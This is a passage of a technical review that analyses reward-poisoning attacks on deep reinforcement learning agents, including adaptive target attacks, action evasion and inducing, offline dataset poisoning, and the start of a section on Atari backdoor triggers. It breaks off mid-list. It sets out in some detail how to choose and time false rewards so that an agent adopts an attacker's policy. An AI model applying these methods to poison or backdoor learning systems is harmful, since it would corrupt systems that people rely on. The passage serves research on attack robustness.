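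Assuming that the learning algorithm succeeds in any environment is a strong assumption. Deep reinforcement learning algorithms fail on many ordinary tasks, especially when rewards are rare, and a false reward function could make an easy task hard. Xu and Singh weaken the assumption to cover only a "feasible set" of environments, then assume that the environment their attack creates is in that set. This is more plausible, but only an experiment can show whether it holds for a given task.

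A learner can also earn a good return without taking the expected actions. If two actions are equally good in every state, a learner that picks between them at random earns the best possible return but differs from any one optimal policy on half its steps. The condition on actions therefore makes sense only if one policy is clearly the best under the false rewards.

Exploration also sets a lower bound on δ. Suppose a DQN with three actions acts at random for the first fifth of training and on 10% of steps afterwards. Even if it has learned the best policy by the end of the first fifth, it departs from that policy on about 19% of all steps.

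The experiments also depart from the theory. Xu and colleagues cap the total change in each episode, so the false reward for a given action depends on how much the attacker has already changed the rewards in that episode. Once the attacker has used up its budget for the whole run, the agent receives the true rewards again.

### Why random changes often do nothing

The simplest black-box attack adds a constant Δ to the reward at randomly chosen steps. If it does this with probability κ at each step, it changes a policy's return by κΔL on average, where L is the policy's average episode length. When all policies have episodes of the same length, as in HalfCheetah, every return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best, just as subtracting 2 from both rewards in the two-action case did not change which action was best.

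Where episode lengths vary, the attack can work in principle, but the budgets that Xu and colleagues allow are usually too small. In CartPole, each step gives a reward of 1, and the attack can change it by at most 5. Subtracting 5 on 20% of steps, the largest share they tested, lowers the average reward per step to 0. With any smaller share, balancing the pole for longer still earns more reward. In MountainCar, each step gives a reward of −1 until the car reaches the top, and the attack can change it by at most 2.5. Subtracting reward gives the agent more reason to finish quickly. Adding 2.5 on 20% of steps only raises the average reward per step to −0.5, so reaching the top quickly is still best.

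The experiments mostly agree, with random timing the least effective attack in most cases. In HalfCheetah, however, altering 1% of rewards at random times lowered the best policy's return from 9,341 to 6,622 for DDPG and from 9,610 to 7,694 for TD3, while the calculation above predicts no loss. Large random shocks may have disturbed the critics, or the gap may partly reflect variation between runs, but the learners here don't seem to meet the assumption.

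Reversing the sign of every reward seems more promising, because the worst policy then becomes the best. But the attacker has to keep changing rewards even after the learner has adopted the bad policy. When the attacker could change rewards on only 1% of steps in Hopper, TD3's best policy scored 3,157, compared with 3,502 without an attack, and there was no visible effect on SAC. Researchers have tested supposedly robust learners against this attack, but a learner that withstands it could still be quite vulnerable to other attacks.

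Xu and colleagues conclude from this that the attacker should make sure policies that do well under the false rewards do badly under the true ones, and should not change the rewards for the actions it wants the learner to settle on.

### Action evasion and action inducing

In the *action evasion* attack, the attacker generates a random policy, keeps it fixed, and subtracts Δ from the reward whenever the agent's action matches that policy's action. The agent learns to avoid one arbitrary action in each state. Xu and colleagues give the example of a maze in which some crossroads have only one correct direction. With ten such crossroads and four directions at each, the attack has a 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, chance of ruling out the correct direction at one or more of them, and one is enough to keep the agent from reaching the exit.

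In an open room, the agent could walk around the forbidden moves. The *action inducing* attack reverses the penalty by subtracting Δ from the reward whenever the agent's action differs from the random policy's. The learner then adopts the random policy, which will rarely find the way out.

As in the two-action example, both attacks need to alter fewer rewards as they succeed. With discrete actions, the bound on the number of altered steps is ((1 − p)δ + p)T. If δ and p are both 0.05, the attacker alters fewer than 10% of rewards. In MountainCar, the agents rarely took penalised actions after the first few training epochs.

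When actions are continuous, the attacker also has to choose a radius r within which two actions count as matching. A larger radius makes action evasion stronger because it rules out more behaviour, while a smaller one makes action inducing stronger. If the radius is very large or very small, the false task may become too hard to learn.

### What the untargeted attacks achieved

Xu and colleagues tested eight tasks, from CartPole to Walker2d, using two DQN variants for discrete actions and DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO for continuous ones. Training lasted 80,000 to 600,000 steps, and the attacker altered the reward on 0.5% to 20% of them. The action evasion and action inducing attacks usually did serious damage. The most detailed figures are for Hopper. Each is the return of the best policy at any point in training, averaged over 10 runs. An unattacked learner reached about 3,500.

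| Learner and attack in Hopper | 0.5% of rewards altered | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, random timing | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
| TD3, random timing | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, action evasion | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

With rewards altered at 2% of steps (12,000 of 600,000), action evasion kept both learners from finding a policy that hops. But each altered reward changed by 25, while a very good Hopper policy earns only about 4 per step. Action inducing did less damage at 2% than at 1% for both learners, probably because results varied so much between runs.

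Which attack works better depends on the task. Action evasion was much stronger in HalfCheetah against DDPG, while action inducing was stronger in MountainCar against dueling DQN, which estimates the value of a state and the advantages of its actions separately. A black-box attacker would have to choose an attack without knowing which will work better.

The attacks failed in a few cases, including dueling DQN in LunarLander. Xu and colleagues suggest that the efficient-learner assumption may not hold there, but they didn't test that explanation.

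Some prior knowledge helps a great deal. If the attacker owns a good policy for the task, it can run action evasion against that policy and punish exactly the actions that work. Xu and colleagues tried this on PPO in Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, using Sun and colleagues' code and a per-rollout power of 1:

| Attack on PPO in Swimmer | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 30.07 |
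| VA2C-P, black-box | 25.49 |
| Action evasion, random policy | 14.75 |
| Action evasion, medium policy | 7.08 |
| Action evasion, expert policy | −2.16 |

The comparison has some weaknesses. A good Swimmer policy earns about 120, so this version of PPO was learning poorly even without an attack. The budget was also large, since the best and worst policies differ by only 0.12 in reward per step.

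### The adaptive target attack

Action inducing already teaches a policy, though a worthless one. Xu and Singh use the same idea to install a policy of the attacker's choice, π†. Their adaptive target attack gives the learner the reward

$$\hat R(s,a) = R(s,a) - \Delta \cdot d\big(a, \pi^\dagger(s)\big)$$

With discrete actions, the attacker subtracts Δ from the reward whenever the agent takes a non-target action. With continuous actions, the penalty grows with the distance between the agent's action and the target action. If Δ is 50 and that distance is a tenth of the maximum, the attacker subtracts 5. The attacker needs only enough memory to store the target policy and enough computing power to evaluate it once per step.

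A penalty proportional to the distance from the target action gives the learner a direction to move from anywhere in the action space. It also has a sharp corner at the target, so it can outweigh the gain from even small departures. Suppose that moving a distance d from the target gains 5d in true reward. A penalty of 50d outweighs this gain at any distance, so the target action is best. A penalty of 50d² is smaller than the gain when d is below 0.1, and the learner would settle at a distance of 0.05.

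### How large does the penalty have to be?

For the attack to work, the target policy must be the best one under the false rewards. Let V(π) be the true return of a policy π, and let D(π) be the total distance between its actions and the target actions, added up over an episode. Its return under the false rewards is then V(π) − Δ·D(π). The target policy never pays a penalty, so it is the best if, for every other policy π,

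$$V(\pi^\dagger) > V(\pi) - \Delta\, D(\pi) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \Delta > \frac{V(\pi) - V(\pi^\dagger)}{D(\pi)}$$

Δ must exceed the largest value, over all policies, of the return gained by deviating divided by the amount of deviation. Xu and Singh don't state this threshold, but it follows from an equation in their appendix.

The threshold can differ enormously between tasks that look alike. Consider two tasks with 200-step episodes and discrete actions:

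| Most profitable way to deviate | Return gained | Steps deviating | Threshold for Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different action at every step | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| A different action at one step | 50 | 1 | 50 |

In the second task, the target policy might stop a car just short of a finish line that gives a reward of 50. The learner can cross the line by taking the penalty once, so only a very large penalty deters it. The total gain is half as large as in the first task, but the threshold is 100 times higher. Discounting lowers the threshold when the reward comes late. With a discount factor of 0.99, a gain of 50 that arrives 100 steps after the deviation is worth only about 18 when the learner deviates.

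This shows the limits of the rule Xu and colleagues use to set the per-step cap. The rule starts from the gap between the best and worst episodes divided by the episode length, which for MountainCar is 100/200 = 0.5, as in the first row. It effectively assumes that the gain from deviating is spread evenly over the episode. Their caps are three to seven times this figure, which leaves some room for concentrated gains but wouldn't be enough for the second row.

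The threshold also suggests another explanation for the LunarLander failure. The cap was 4, only 3.3 times the average gap of 1.2 per step, the smallest margin of the eight tasks. LunarLander gives a reward of 100 for a safe landing and -100 for a crash. If twenty well-timed engine firings turn a crash into a landing, deviating gains 200/20 = 10 per step, more than the attacker could subtract. But a low cap would weaken the attack against any learner, and HalfCheetah had almost as small a margin, so this can't fully explain the failure.

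The threshold also depends on the target policy. If that policy is already optimal under the true rewards, deviating from it gains nothing, so in theory any positive Δ is enough. Teaching the agent a useless policy in a task with large rewards requires the largest penalty.

A black-box attacker can't calculate any of this, because the returns depend on the environment. It has to guess Δ or adjust it between attempts. In Xu and Singh's experiments, when Δ was too small, the mismatch was sometimes close to an unattacked agent's. Above the threshold, a larger Δ made the agent take the target actions more often, but each remaining departure from them required a larger perturbation, so the total perturbation didn't always fall. Zhang and colleagues had already proved that similar thresholds exist for tabular learners.

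### The guarantee on total perturbation

Once the target policy is the best under the false rewards, the efficient-learner assumption does the rest. With probability at least 1 − p, the agent's average distance from the target actions is at most δ. In the remaining cases it is at most 1, because no distance can be larger. The expected mismatch is therefore at most δ + p. Since each change is Δ times a distance, the expected total perturbation C satisfies

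$$C \le (\delta + p)\, T\, \Delta$$

For HalfCheetah with 600,000 training steps, Δ = 50, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the total change in reward is at most 0.06 × 600,000 × 50 = 1.8 million, or 3 per step on average. Changing every reward by 50 would total 30 million. If the learner is less precise and δ is 0.30, the bound rises to 9.3 million, or 15.5 per step.

The attacker doesn't know δ in advance, so it can't use this bound to plan how much perturbation it will need. After the attack, the bound adds little, since the total perturbation is exactly Δ times the mismatch times the number of steps. It does show that the attack needs less perturbation when the learner is better. How closely real agents follow the target varies considerably by task.

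Xu and Singh also prove that, among all false reward functions that change each reward by no more than Δ times the distance from the target action, their attack separates the target policy from other policies by the widest possible margin. It does so because it subtracts the maximum allowed amount everywhere. The later journal version, Xu and Singh (2025), *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead presents the adaptive target attack as the one in its framework that needs the smallest per-step change, and adds a proven lower bound on the attack's efficiency. In the new title, "universal" means that the attack should work against any efficient learner.

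The minimum per-step change applies only if the attacker leaves the rewards of target actions unchanged. In the two-action example, the attacker could halve it by also raising the second action's reward. Xu and colleagues mention this tradeoff for action inducing and warn that it means altering rewards at many more steps.

### Why two simpler designs work worse

Xu and Singh compare their attack with one that both punishes and rewards. The *greedy target attack* subtracts Δ from the reward for a non-target action and adds Δ to the reward for a target action. Because it alters every reward, its total perturbation over T steps is ΔT however the learner behaves. In one MountainCar test, Δ was 3 and the total perturbation was capped at an average of 0.3 per step. The greedy attack reaches that cap in the first 24,000 of 240,000 steps. After that, the agent keeps taking the target actions but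 receives lower rewards for them than before.

The adaptive target attack uses its budget more slowly, and its effect lasts longer. When the budget runs out, the rewards for target actions don't change, because the attack never altered them. The agent has been misled only about actions it now seldom tries, so it corrects its errors slowly. In the training logs, the agent's distance from the target rose only late in training and stayed below that of an unattacked agent.

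Rewarding the target actions can also make the wrong policy best, because longer episodes then earn more reward. Suppose the target policy in MountainCar reaches the top in 100 steps. With Δ = 3, each target step earns −1 + 3 = 2, for a total of 200. If five departures from the target policy are enough to miss the top, the episode runs to the 200-step limit and earns 195 × 2 − 5 × 4 = 370, so missing the top is better. Under the adaptive target attack, reaching the top earns −100 and missing it earns −215.

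For continuous actions, Xu and Singh also tried a *neighborhood target attack*, which subtracts a fixed Δ from the reward whenever the action is further than a radius r from the target. If r is large, the learner can settle on an action some distance from the target, but if r is small, it may never find the unpenalised region. HalfCheetah, for example, has six motors, each with a force between −1 and 1. If the target is in the middle of that range and r is a tenth of the maximum distance between any two actions, only about one in 900 uniformly random actions avoids the penalty. All the others receive the same penalty, so the learner can't tell which of them are closer to the target.

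The neighborhood attack did clearly worse than the adaptive one, but the paper describes testing only two radii, the radius of the action space and twice that. Taken literally, the larger radius would never penalise anything, because no two actions are further apart than that. The smaller one would penalise only actions far from an off-centre target. The description is probably loose, and the experiment gives little evidence of how well a carefully chosen radius would do.

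### Learning the size of the change during the attack

The adaptive target attack doesn't determine how large a penalty the environment requires. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024), the attacker works this out from the learner's experience. It can falsify the reward and the next state. It doesn't know the transition probabilities or the learning algorithm, but it does know which next states are possible after each action, so it never reports an impossible one.

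To falsify transitions, the attacker replaces the true next state with probability k, drawing the replacement uniformly at random from the possible next states. In the test maze, a move fails 70% of the time and leaves the agent where it was. With k = 0.5, the agent appears to stay put 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60% of the time. Raising k to 1 makes staying and moving equally likely, which is the largest change the attacker can make to the probabilities.

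The attacker keeps three numbers for each state-action pair: a false reward, the value k, and the action value it wants the learner to end up with. After each batch of the learner's steps, the attacker adjusts all three slightly. The adjustments favour small changes to rewards and transitions, but there is an increasingly heavy penalty wherever the target action's value doesn't exceed the others by a chosen margin. The attacker doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it uses observed transitions instead.

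In the maze, the agent receives a reward of -1 per move and -5 for entering a grey cell. A Q-learner would normally avoid the grey cells, but the target path leads through them. At the cell where the normal and target paths split, the attacked learner ended up preferring the target direction by 1.0, the margin the attacker had set. Li and colleagues report averages over five runs and offer no proof that the method converges. Every iteration supplied one sample for each state and action, so the experiment skipped the exploration that makes real training unpredictable. The learner also used a table again, so the experiment doesn't show whether the attack works on deep agents.

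### Poisoning a stored dataset

An attacker can control which data an online learner collects, because a poisoned agent stops visiting states where it could find better behaviour. In offline reinforcement learning the dataset is fixed, so the agent always has access to the good actions in it. Offline algorithms are also *pessimistic*, meaning they stay close to behaviour the dataset covers. In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) reversed every reward in a Walker2d dataset of medium-quality behaviour, and the score of the offline algorithm CQL fell only from 81.8 to 67.7.

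They therefore replace the efficient-learner assumption with one for offline agents, which expects the learner to find nearly the best policy among those that the dataset covers. Their *policy contrast attack* makes bad policies in this group look good and good ones look bad:

1. Reverse all the rewards in the dataset and train on it, which yields one of the worst policies that the data support.
2. Train repeatedly on the dataset to collect several good policies (five in the experiments).
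3. Raise the reward of actions close to the bad policy's choice, by more the closer they are.
4. Set the reward of actions close to any good policy's choice to a fixed low value.

The attacker always used a different training algorithm from the learner, so the attack didn't depend on knowing which one the learner used. The attacker could change each reward by up to twice the largest reward in the dataset, and the total change equalled that from reversing 30% of the rewards at random. The scores below are averages over five runs, on a scale where an expert earns about 100. "Medium-expert" data combine mediocre and expert behaviour, and "medium-replay" data come from the replay buffer of a mediocre agent.

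| Dataset and learner | No attack | 30% of rewards reversed | Better of two adapted online attacks | Policy contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3-BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 81.3 | 76.2 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3-BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 88.2 | 82.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 1.7 | 37.8 |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 73.1 |
| Walker2d medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 37.5 | 31.9 |
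| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 19.2 | 30.3 |

Policy contrast did the most damage in four of the six cases and lowered the combined score by about a third. But learners trained on expert data still performed fairly well under it. An attack adapted from Xu, Zeng and Singh's earlier work on online reinforcement learning did far more harm in HalfCheetah medium-replay. Policy contrast became slightly stronger under a tighter per-reward cap with the same total perturbation, apparently because the attacker spread its changes over more of the data.

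The attack also needs more access than the online attacks do, because the attacker must hold the entire dataset and train on it several times before changing anything. A dishonest supplier of training data could do this, but someone who intercepts rewards one at a time could not.

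## How reliably do agents learn the target behaviour in control tasks?

In all the control tasks with published figures, agents took the target actions more often under a targeted attack than without one, but how closely they followed the target varied widely. In Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a pendulum of two linked rods, the mismatch with a random target policy fell from 0.68 to 0.02. In Walker2d, the mismatch with a mediocre walking policy fell only from 0.50 to 0.33.

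Two groups produced nearly all of this evidence, and their experiments hardly overlap:

| | Sun and colleagues | Xu and Singh |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | VA2C-P | adaptive target attack |
| Tasks | CartPole, LunarLander | MountainCar, Acrobot, CartPole, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d |
| Learners | policy-gradient | two DQN variants, DDPG, TD3, SAC |
| Target policy | the same action in every state | random, medium or expert |
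| Measure | share of target actions | mismatch |
| Runs per result | 10 | 10 |

### The same action in every state

VA2C-P succeeded with the target "always go right" in both CartPole and LunarLander, using attack power that Sun and colleagues describe as relatively small.

An unattacked agent also goes right some of the time. Keeping the pole up in CartPole takes about as many pushes right as left, so a well-trained agent scores about 50%. LunarLander has four actions, so a random agent scores 25%.

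The target is demanding because an agent that follows it loses nearly all its reward. An agent that always pushes right in CartPole drops the pole after about ten steps, while a trained agent keeps it up for hundreds. But a network can represent the target very easily. The last layer adds a constant to the score of each action, and raising the constant for "right" far enough makes the agent go right in every state. Each poisoned step also pushes the network in the same direction in every state, so the spillover between similar states always helps the attacker.

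A useful target policy usually requires different actions in different states, so the false rewards have to pull the network in different directions. Xu and Singh call constant targets "naive" and argue that they don't represent practical attacks.

The average over 10 runs also doesn't show how often the attack worked. An average of 80% could mean that the learner went right 80% of the time in every run, or that it always went right in eight runs and never in the other two.

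### Random, medium and expert targets

Xu and Singh tested three kinds of target policy. A random policy usually performs badly, an expert policy is about the best that a good learner can find, and a medium policy performs about halfway between the two. They got the medium and expert policies by training another agent, always with a different algorithm from the learner under attack, and saving its policy when it reached the intended performance.

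The penalty Δ for the largest possible departure from the target was the same for all three targets in a task. The figures below come from the 2023 version of the paper. The last column is the percentage by which the attack reduced the mismatch.

| Task and learner | Δ | Target | Mismatch, no attack | Mismatch, attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN | 5 | random | 0.68 | 0.02 | 97% |
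| | | medium | 0.36 | 0.08 | 78% |
| | | expert | 0.33 | 0.09 | 73% |
| CartPole, dueling DQN | 5 | random | 0.53 | 0.11 | 79% |
| | | medium | 0.41 | 0.23 | 44% |
| | | expert | 0.44 | 0.24 | 45% |
| Hopper, DDPG | 20 | random | 0.42 | 0.08 | 81% |
| | | medium | 0.54 | 0.17 | 69% |
| | | expert | 0.52 | 0.21 | 60% |
| Walker2d, SAC | 30 | random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 68% |
| | | medium | 0.50 | 0.33 | 34% |
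| | | expert | 0.54 | 0.30 | 44% |

The main experiments trained a double dueling DQN for 240,000 steps in MountainCar and TD3 for 600,000 steps in HalfCheetah. Plots of the results show that in both tasks the mismatch was small when Δ was large enough, and the agent's actions moved gradually closer to the target during training.

Most results varied little between runs, with margins of ±0.01 or ±0.02, except in CartPole, where the mismatch was 0.11 ± 0.08 with the random target and 0.24 ± 0.10 with the expert target. The paper calls these margins confidence intervals but doesn't give the confidence level.

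The earlier action inducing attack, which also teaches a random policy, was less consistent with a small attack budget. When Xu and colleagues used it on SAC in Hopper and altered 1% of the rewards, the best policy scored 2,224 on average across 10 runs, with a reported variance of 1,118 that is probably a standard deviation. An unattacked agent scored about 3,500, so the attack must have done little damage in some runs.

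### What a mismatch of 0.30 means

An agent that picks actions at random has a mismatch of 0.50 in CartPole, which has two actions, and 0.67 in Acrobot, which has three. The unattacked learner's 0.68 in Acrobot is therefore about chance level.

In CartPole, the unattacked learner had a mismatch of 0.44 with the expert policy, which is not much better than chance. It may still have balanced the pole well, because two good policies can push left and right at different moments and both keep the pole up.

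With continuous actions, the mismatch can be read as a typical error per motor. Walker2d has six motors, each with a force between −1 and 1, so the largest possible distance between two actions is 2√6. If every motor is off by the same amount e, the distance is e√6, and the mismatch is

$$d = \frac{e\sqrt{6}}{2\sqrt{6}} = \frac{e}{2}$$

A mismatch of 0.30 corresponds to every motor being off by 0.6, or 30% of its range, so the robot would probably move quite differently than it would under the target policy.

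The unattacked Walker2d learner was 0.54 away from the expert on this scale, further than two actions chosen uniformly at random, which are about 0.4 apart. This can happen when good policies push the motors close to their limits, because two different ways of walking will then often push a motor towards opposite limits at the same moment.

The low value of 0.31 for the random target in Walker2d has a similar explanation. No action can be more than 0.5 away from a target action in the middle of the range, and uniformly random actions are about 0.3 away on average. The random target policy probably stayed near the middle of the range, so even an unattacked agent was never very far from it.

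Exploration also keeps the mismatch above zero. A common DDPG setting adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each motor, which alone gives a mismatch of about 0.05. The 0.08 for the random target in Hopper may therefore be close to the lowest value the attack could have reached.

### Why good policies were harder to teach

In all four tasks, the attack brought the agent closer to the random target than to the medium or expert one. The theory behind the attack suggests the opposite, because a useless target policy requires a larger penalty than a good one.

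The remaining mismatch with the expert targets is therefore more likely to come from the learner being some way from the best policy for most of its training than from a penalty that was too small. The mismatch of 0.30 in Walker2d fits poorly with the assumption that the learner is efficient.

They don't explain why random targets were easier, but there are at least two plausible reasons:

- **Fewer states to learn.** A random policy soon drops the pole in CartPole, and in Hopper and Walker2d the robot soon falls over, which ends the episode. As the agent adopts the policy, it sees only the states near the start. To follow an expert, it must learn the right action at every moment of a long run.
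- **Simpler behaviour.** If the random policy was a network with untrained parameters, its output probably changed little from state to state. That would make it similar to "always go right".

Both explanations suggest that the success of VA2C-P with a constant target is weak evidence that it could teach more complicated behaviour.

They also noticed that unattacked agents in HalfCheetah and MountainCar moved closer to the medium and expert targets during training, and they suggest that good policies resemble each other. The Acrobot and CartPole results fit this, since the unattacked agents were closer to the expert than to the random policy. In Hopper and Walker2d, the unattacked agents were further from the expert, so two good policies for a walking robot don't necessarily choose similar actions.

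### What the average doesn't show

The mismatch is an average over all of training, so it doesn't show what the agent had learned by the end. For example, two CartPole agents can both have a mismatch of 0.24. One, which an attacker would much prefer, acts at random for the first 48% of training and then follows the target exactly. The other takes the wrong action on 24% of steps throughout.

The training logs for MountainCar and HalfCheetah suggest that real agents are somewhere in between. The agent's distance from the target fell over time, so late in training it was closer to the target than the average implies, at least while the attack was running. A deployed agent also usually stops exploring, which would reduce the distance further.

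The measure may also overstate how reliably agents learn the target behaviour. It covers only the states the agent visited during training, and the target policy might visit different ones. Small errors also add up when a behaviour takes many steps. If an agent independently chooses the target action 76% of the time, it takes ten target actions in a row only about 6% of the time.

The results for the adaptive target attack include the returns of the target policies but not those of the agents trained to follow them. The agents' true returns would have been a useful second measure. The expert target in CartPole earns 500 per episode, so an agent that had learned it would earn about 500 as well. A low return would show that the agent hadn't copied the expert, although an agent could also earn a high return with a different policy.

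### How limited is the budget?

Xu and Singh describe the budgets as limited. They define C as the total perturbation over all of training, but every value of C in their results table equals the mismatch multiplied by Δ, which is the average perturbation per step. For the expert target in Walker2d, C is 0.30 × 30 = 9.0. If that run lasted 600,000 steps, like the one in HalfCheetah, the total would be 5.4 million.

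The expert policy for Walker2d earns a true reward of 4,622 per episode, or about 4.6 per step if an episode lasts 1,000 steps. On average, the attacker changed the rewards by almost twice that per-step amount.

| Task and target | Average change per step | Target's true reward per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, expert | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Hopper, medium | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Hopper, expert | 4.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
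| Walker2d, medium | 9.9 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Walker2d, expert | 9.0 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 7.5 (cap) | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 7.5 (cap) | 12.8 | 0.6 |

For HalfCheetah, the table uses the highest tested cap on the average change. The ratios for the medium policies in Hopper and Walker2d may be too high, because a robot using one of these policies often falls over before step 1,000, and its reward per step is then higher than the value used in the table.

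These averages also don't show that the attacker's penalties are largest at the start of training, when the agent is still far from the target. In Walker2d, an agent with a mismatch of 0.54 loses about 16 reward per step. An untrained robot earns much less than 4.6, so the penalties make up most of the reward it receives.

The answer depends on what "limited" is compared with:

- Compared with the largest change the attacker could make, the budgets are small. Penalising every step by the full 30 in Walker2d would cost more than three times as much as the attack on the expert target did.
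- Compared with the true rewards, they are large in most of these cases.
- In terms of the number of rewards changed, they are as large as possible with continuous actions, because the agent almost never matches the target exactly and the attacker alters nearly every reward. With discrete actions, the attacker altered only 2% of rewards for the random target in Acrobot and 24% for the expert target in CartPole.

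The budgets are also much larger than those in the earlier untargeted experiments. In Hopper, Xu and colleagues changed up to 2% of rewards by 25 each, an average of at most 0.5 per step, while the adaptive target attack used between 1.6 and 4.2. In Walker2d, its average change of 9.0 per step adds up to 9,000 over a full episode. This would exceed the earlier limit on the total change per episode, because the best and worst returns in Walker2d differ by only about 5,000.

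The attack budget Δ may have been larger than necessary, especially for the expert targets. In theory, a much smaller Δ would still make an expert policy optimal under the false rewards. Results for several values of Δ exist only for MountainCar and HalfCheetah, so the smallest sufficient budget for the other tasks is unknown.

### Rewards outside the normal range

Large penalties also produce rewards that are impossible in the original task. In CartPole, every true reward is 1, but under the attack an agent receives −4 for a non-target action. With the expert target, the average reward over training was 1 − 1.2 = −0.2.

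If the trainer rejects any reward outside the range from 0 to 1, an attacker who wants the agent to always push right can penalise each left push by at most 1. An agent that always pushes right earns about 10 before the pole falls. An agent that balances the pole for 500 steps pushes left about half the time and still earns 500 − 250 = 250, so a good learner won't adopt the target behaviour. The attacker would need a penalty of at least (500 − 10)/250, or about 2, which means a reward of −1 or lower for each left push.

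According to a theoretical result in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an attacker who can manipulate only rewards can't guarantee success when the rewards are bounded. But if the target policy already earns a high return, a penalty within the normal range may be enough for the attack to succeed.

### What happens when the budget runs out

In a second set of experiments, Xu and Singh gave the attacker a fixed total budget, and the attack stopped when it was used up. The highest budgets allowed an average change of 0.3 per step in MountainCar and 7.5 in HalfCheetah. With per-step caps of 3 and 50, these budgets could cover an average mismatch of up to 0.10 in MountainCar and 0.15 in HalfCheetah.

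How long the budget lasts depends mostly on how often the agent still departs from the target behaviour after learning it. Suppose the mismatch rate in MountainCar starts at 0.6 and moves halfway to its final level every 10,000 steps. The budget allows 24,000 penalties over 240,000 steps. If the final level is 0.05, the attacker needs about 20,000 penalties and never runs out. If it is 0.10, the budget runs out at about step 168,000, with 30% of training left.

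The training logs show a similar pattern. The distance from the target fell quickly and stayed low for a long time. Any rise was late and slow, because the agent rarely tried the actions the attack had misled it about.

This is evidence that the behaviour persists for a while, but how long it lasts may depend on the type of learner. Both learners in these experiments, double dueling DQN and TD3, use a replay buffer. Replay buffers commonly hold a million steps, which is more than either agent took in the whole run. With a buffer that large, the learner would keep training on false rewards until the end of the run, even after the attacker had stopped sending them.

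An on-policy learner such as PPO would train only on true rewards once the attack had ended, so it would probably recover faster, particularly because its policy keeps choosing some non-target actions at random. Neither group tested this. The logs also end with the run, so they don't cover a long period of clean training afterwards.

### Comparisons with simpler attacks

Xu and Singh used the greedy and neighborhood target attacks as baselines, because no earlier attack fitted their assumptions about the attacker. Without a limit on the total perturbation, the greedy attack left a similar mismatch between the learned and target behaviour to the adaptive attack, but it needed a much larger total perturbation.

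When the total attack budget was capped, the adaptive attack did best. Under the two alternatives, the agent's distance from the target began to rise much sooner and faster, and the agent sometimes ended up further from the target than an unattacked one. With the greedy attack, this is probably because the rewards for target actions drop suddenly when the budget runs out.

### The adaptive target attack against VA2C-P

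The only direct comparison between the two main targeted attacks, in which they were about equally effective and the adaptive one ran about 50 times faster, took place in Swimmer with a PPO learner. The attacker could poison every rollout with a power of 0.5, and the adaptive attack used Δ = 1. VA2C-P had the advantages of white-box access and of a limit that suited it, but other features of the test also make it hard to generalise from the result:

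- The target was a single action, the easiest kind to teach, because the code of Sun and colleagues supports only constant target policies.
- The budget was large. A power of 0.5 is about four times the gap in reward per step between the best and worst Swimmer policies.
- The attacker poisoned every rollout, so VA2C-P gained nothing from its ability to choose the most vulnerable ones.

A test that let the attacker poison only a third of the rollouts would give more evidence about which attack is better when the budget is small.

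Xu and colleagues also measured running times in their earlier untargeted comparison in Swimmer. For 600 episodes of 1,000 steps, the black-box version of VA2C-P took 7,049.5 seconds, or almost 12 seconds per episode, while action evasion took 135.7 seconds, or about a quarter of a second per episode.

They attribute the unattacked PPO learner's poor performance in that test to differences between implementations of the algorithm. An attack's effect in one implementation may therefore not carry over to another.

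### Newer evidence

No independent group appears to have repeated either set of targeted experiments. Xu and Singh again report, in the abstract of their 2025 journal version, that the adaptive target attack leads agents to various target policies with limited budgets. Their claim that it works against any efficient learner has the weakest support in Walker2d, where the mismatch stayed at 0.30 or more for both of the good target policies.

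The targeted experiments also don't test whether the total amount of poisoning grows more slowly than the length of training, as Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues require of an attackable environment. Xu and Singh report only one training length per task, so their results can't show whether the amount of poisoning per step keeps falling as training gets longer.

The attack cost per step probably stops falling at some point for learners that never stop exploring. If DDPG's noise keeps the mismatch in Hopper at 0.05 or more, a penalty of 20 gives a cost of at least 1 per step for as long as the attack continues. The total cost then grows in proportion to the length of training, even if the agent has learned the target perfectly. Training the same agent for two or three times as long would show how much of the 1.6 per step for the random target came from initially teaching it the target and how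 much from its continued exploration.

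## What do the Atari experiments show?

Most of the Atari results concern backdoors, which make the agent take one chosen action whenever a trigger is on the screen and leave the rest of its play normal. This is a narrower goal than teaching the agent a whole target policy. The attacks that do teach a whole policy, such as the one by Xu and Singh, ran on control tasks, where the agent's input is a short list of numbers rather than the stack of screen images used in Atari games. Behzadan and Munir's 2017 attack on a DQN playing Pong did aim at a whole policy, but it altered the frames, not the rewards.

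Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered frames in which the agent takes the target action. The *return kept* is the agent's score without the trigger, as a percentage of an unattacked agent's score. Like the mismatch, the success rate needs a baseline, because an agent that picks actions at random takes any given action 25% of the time in Breakout, which has four actions, and about 17% of the time in Qbert or Space Invaders, which have six.

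### How false rewards install a backdoor

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, built what they believed to be the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learners. Their learner was a parallel version of A2C, and the attack repeats these steps throughout training:

1. At regular intervals, the attacker paints a 3 × 3 patch in the top left corner of the latest frame.
2. The agent chooses an action after seeing the altered frame.
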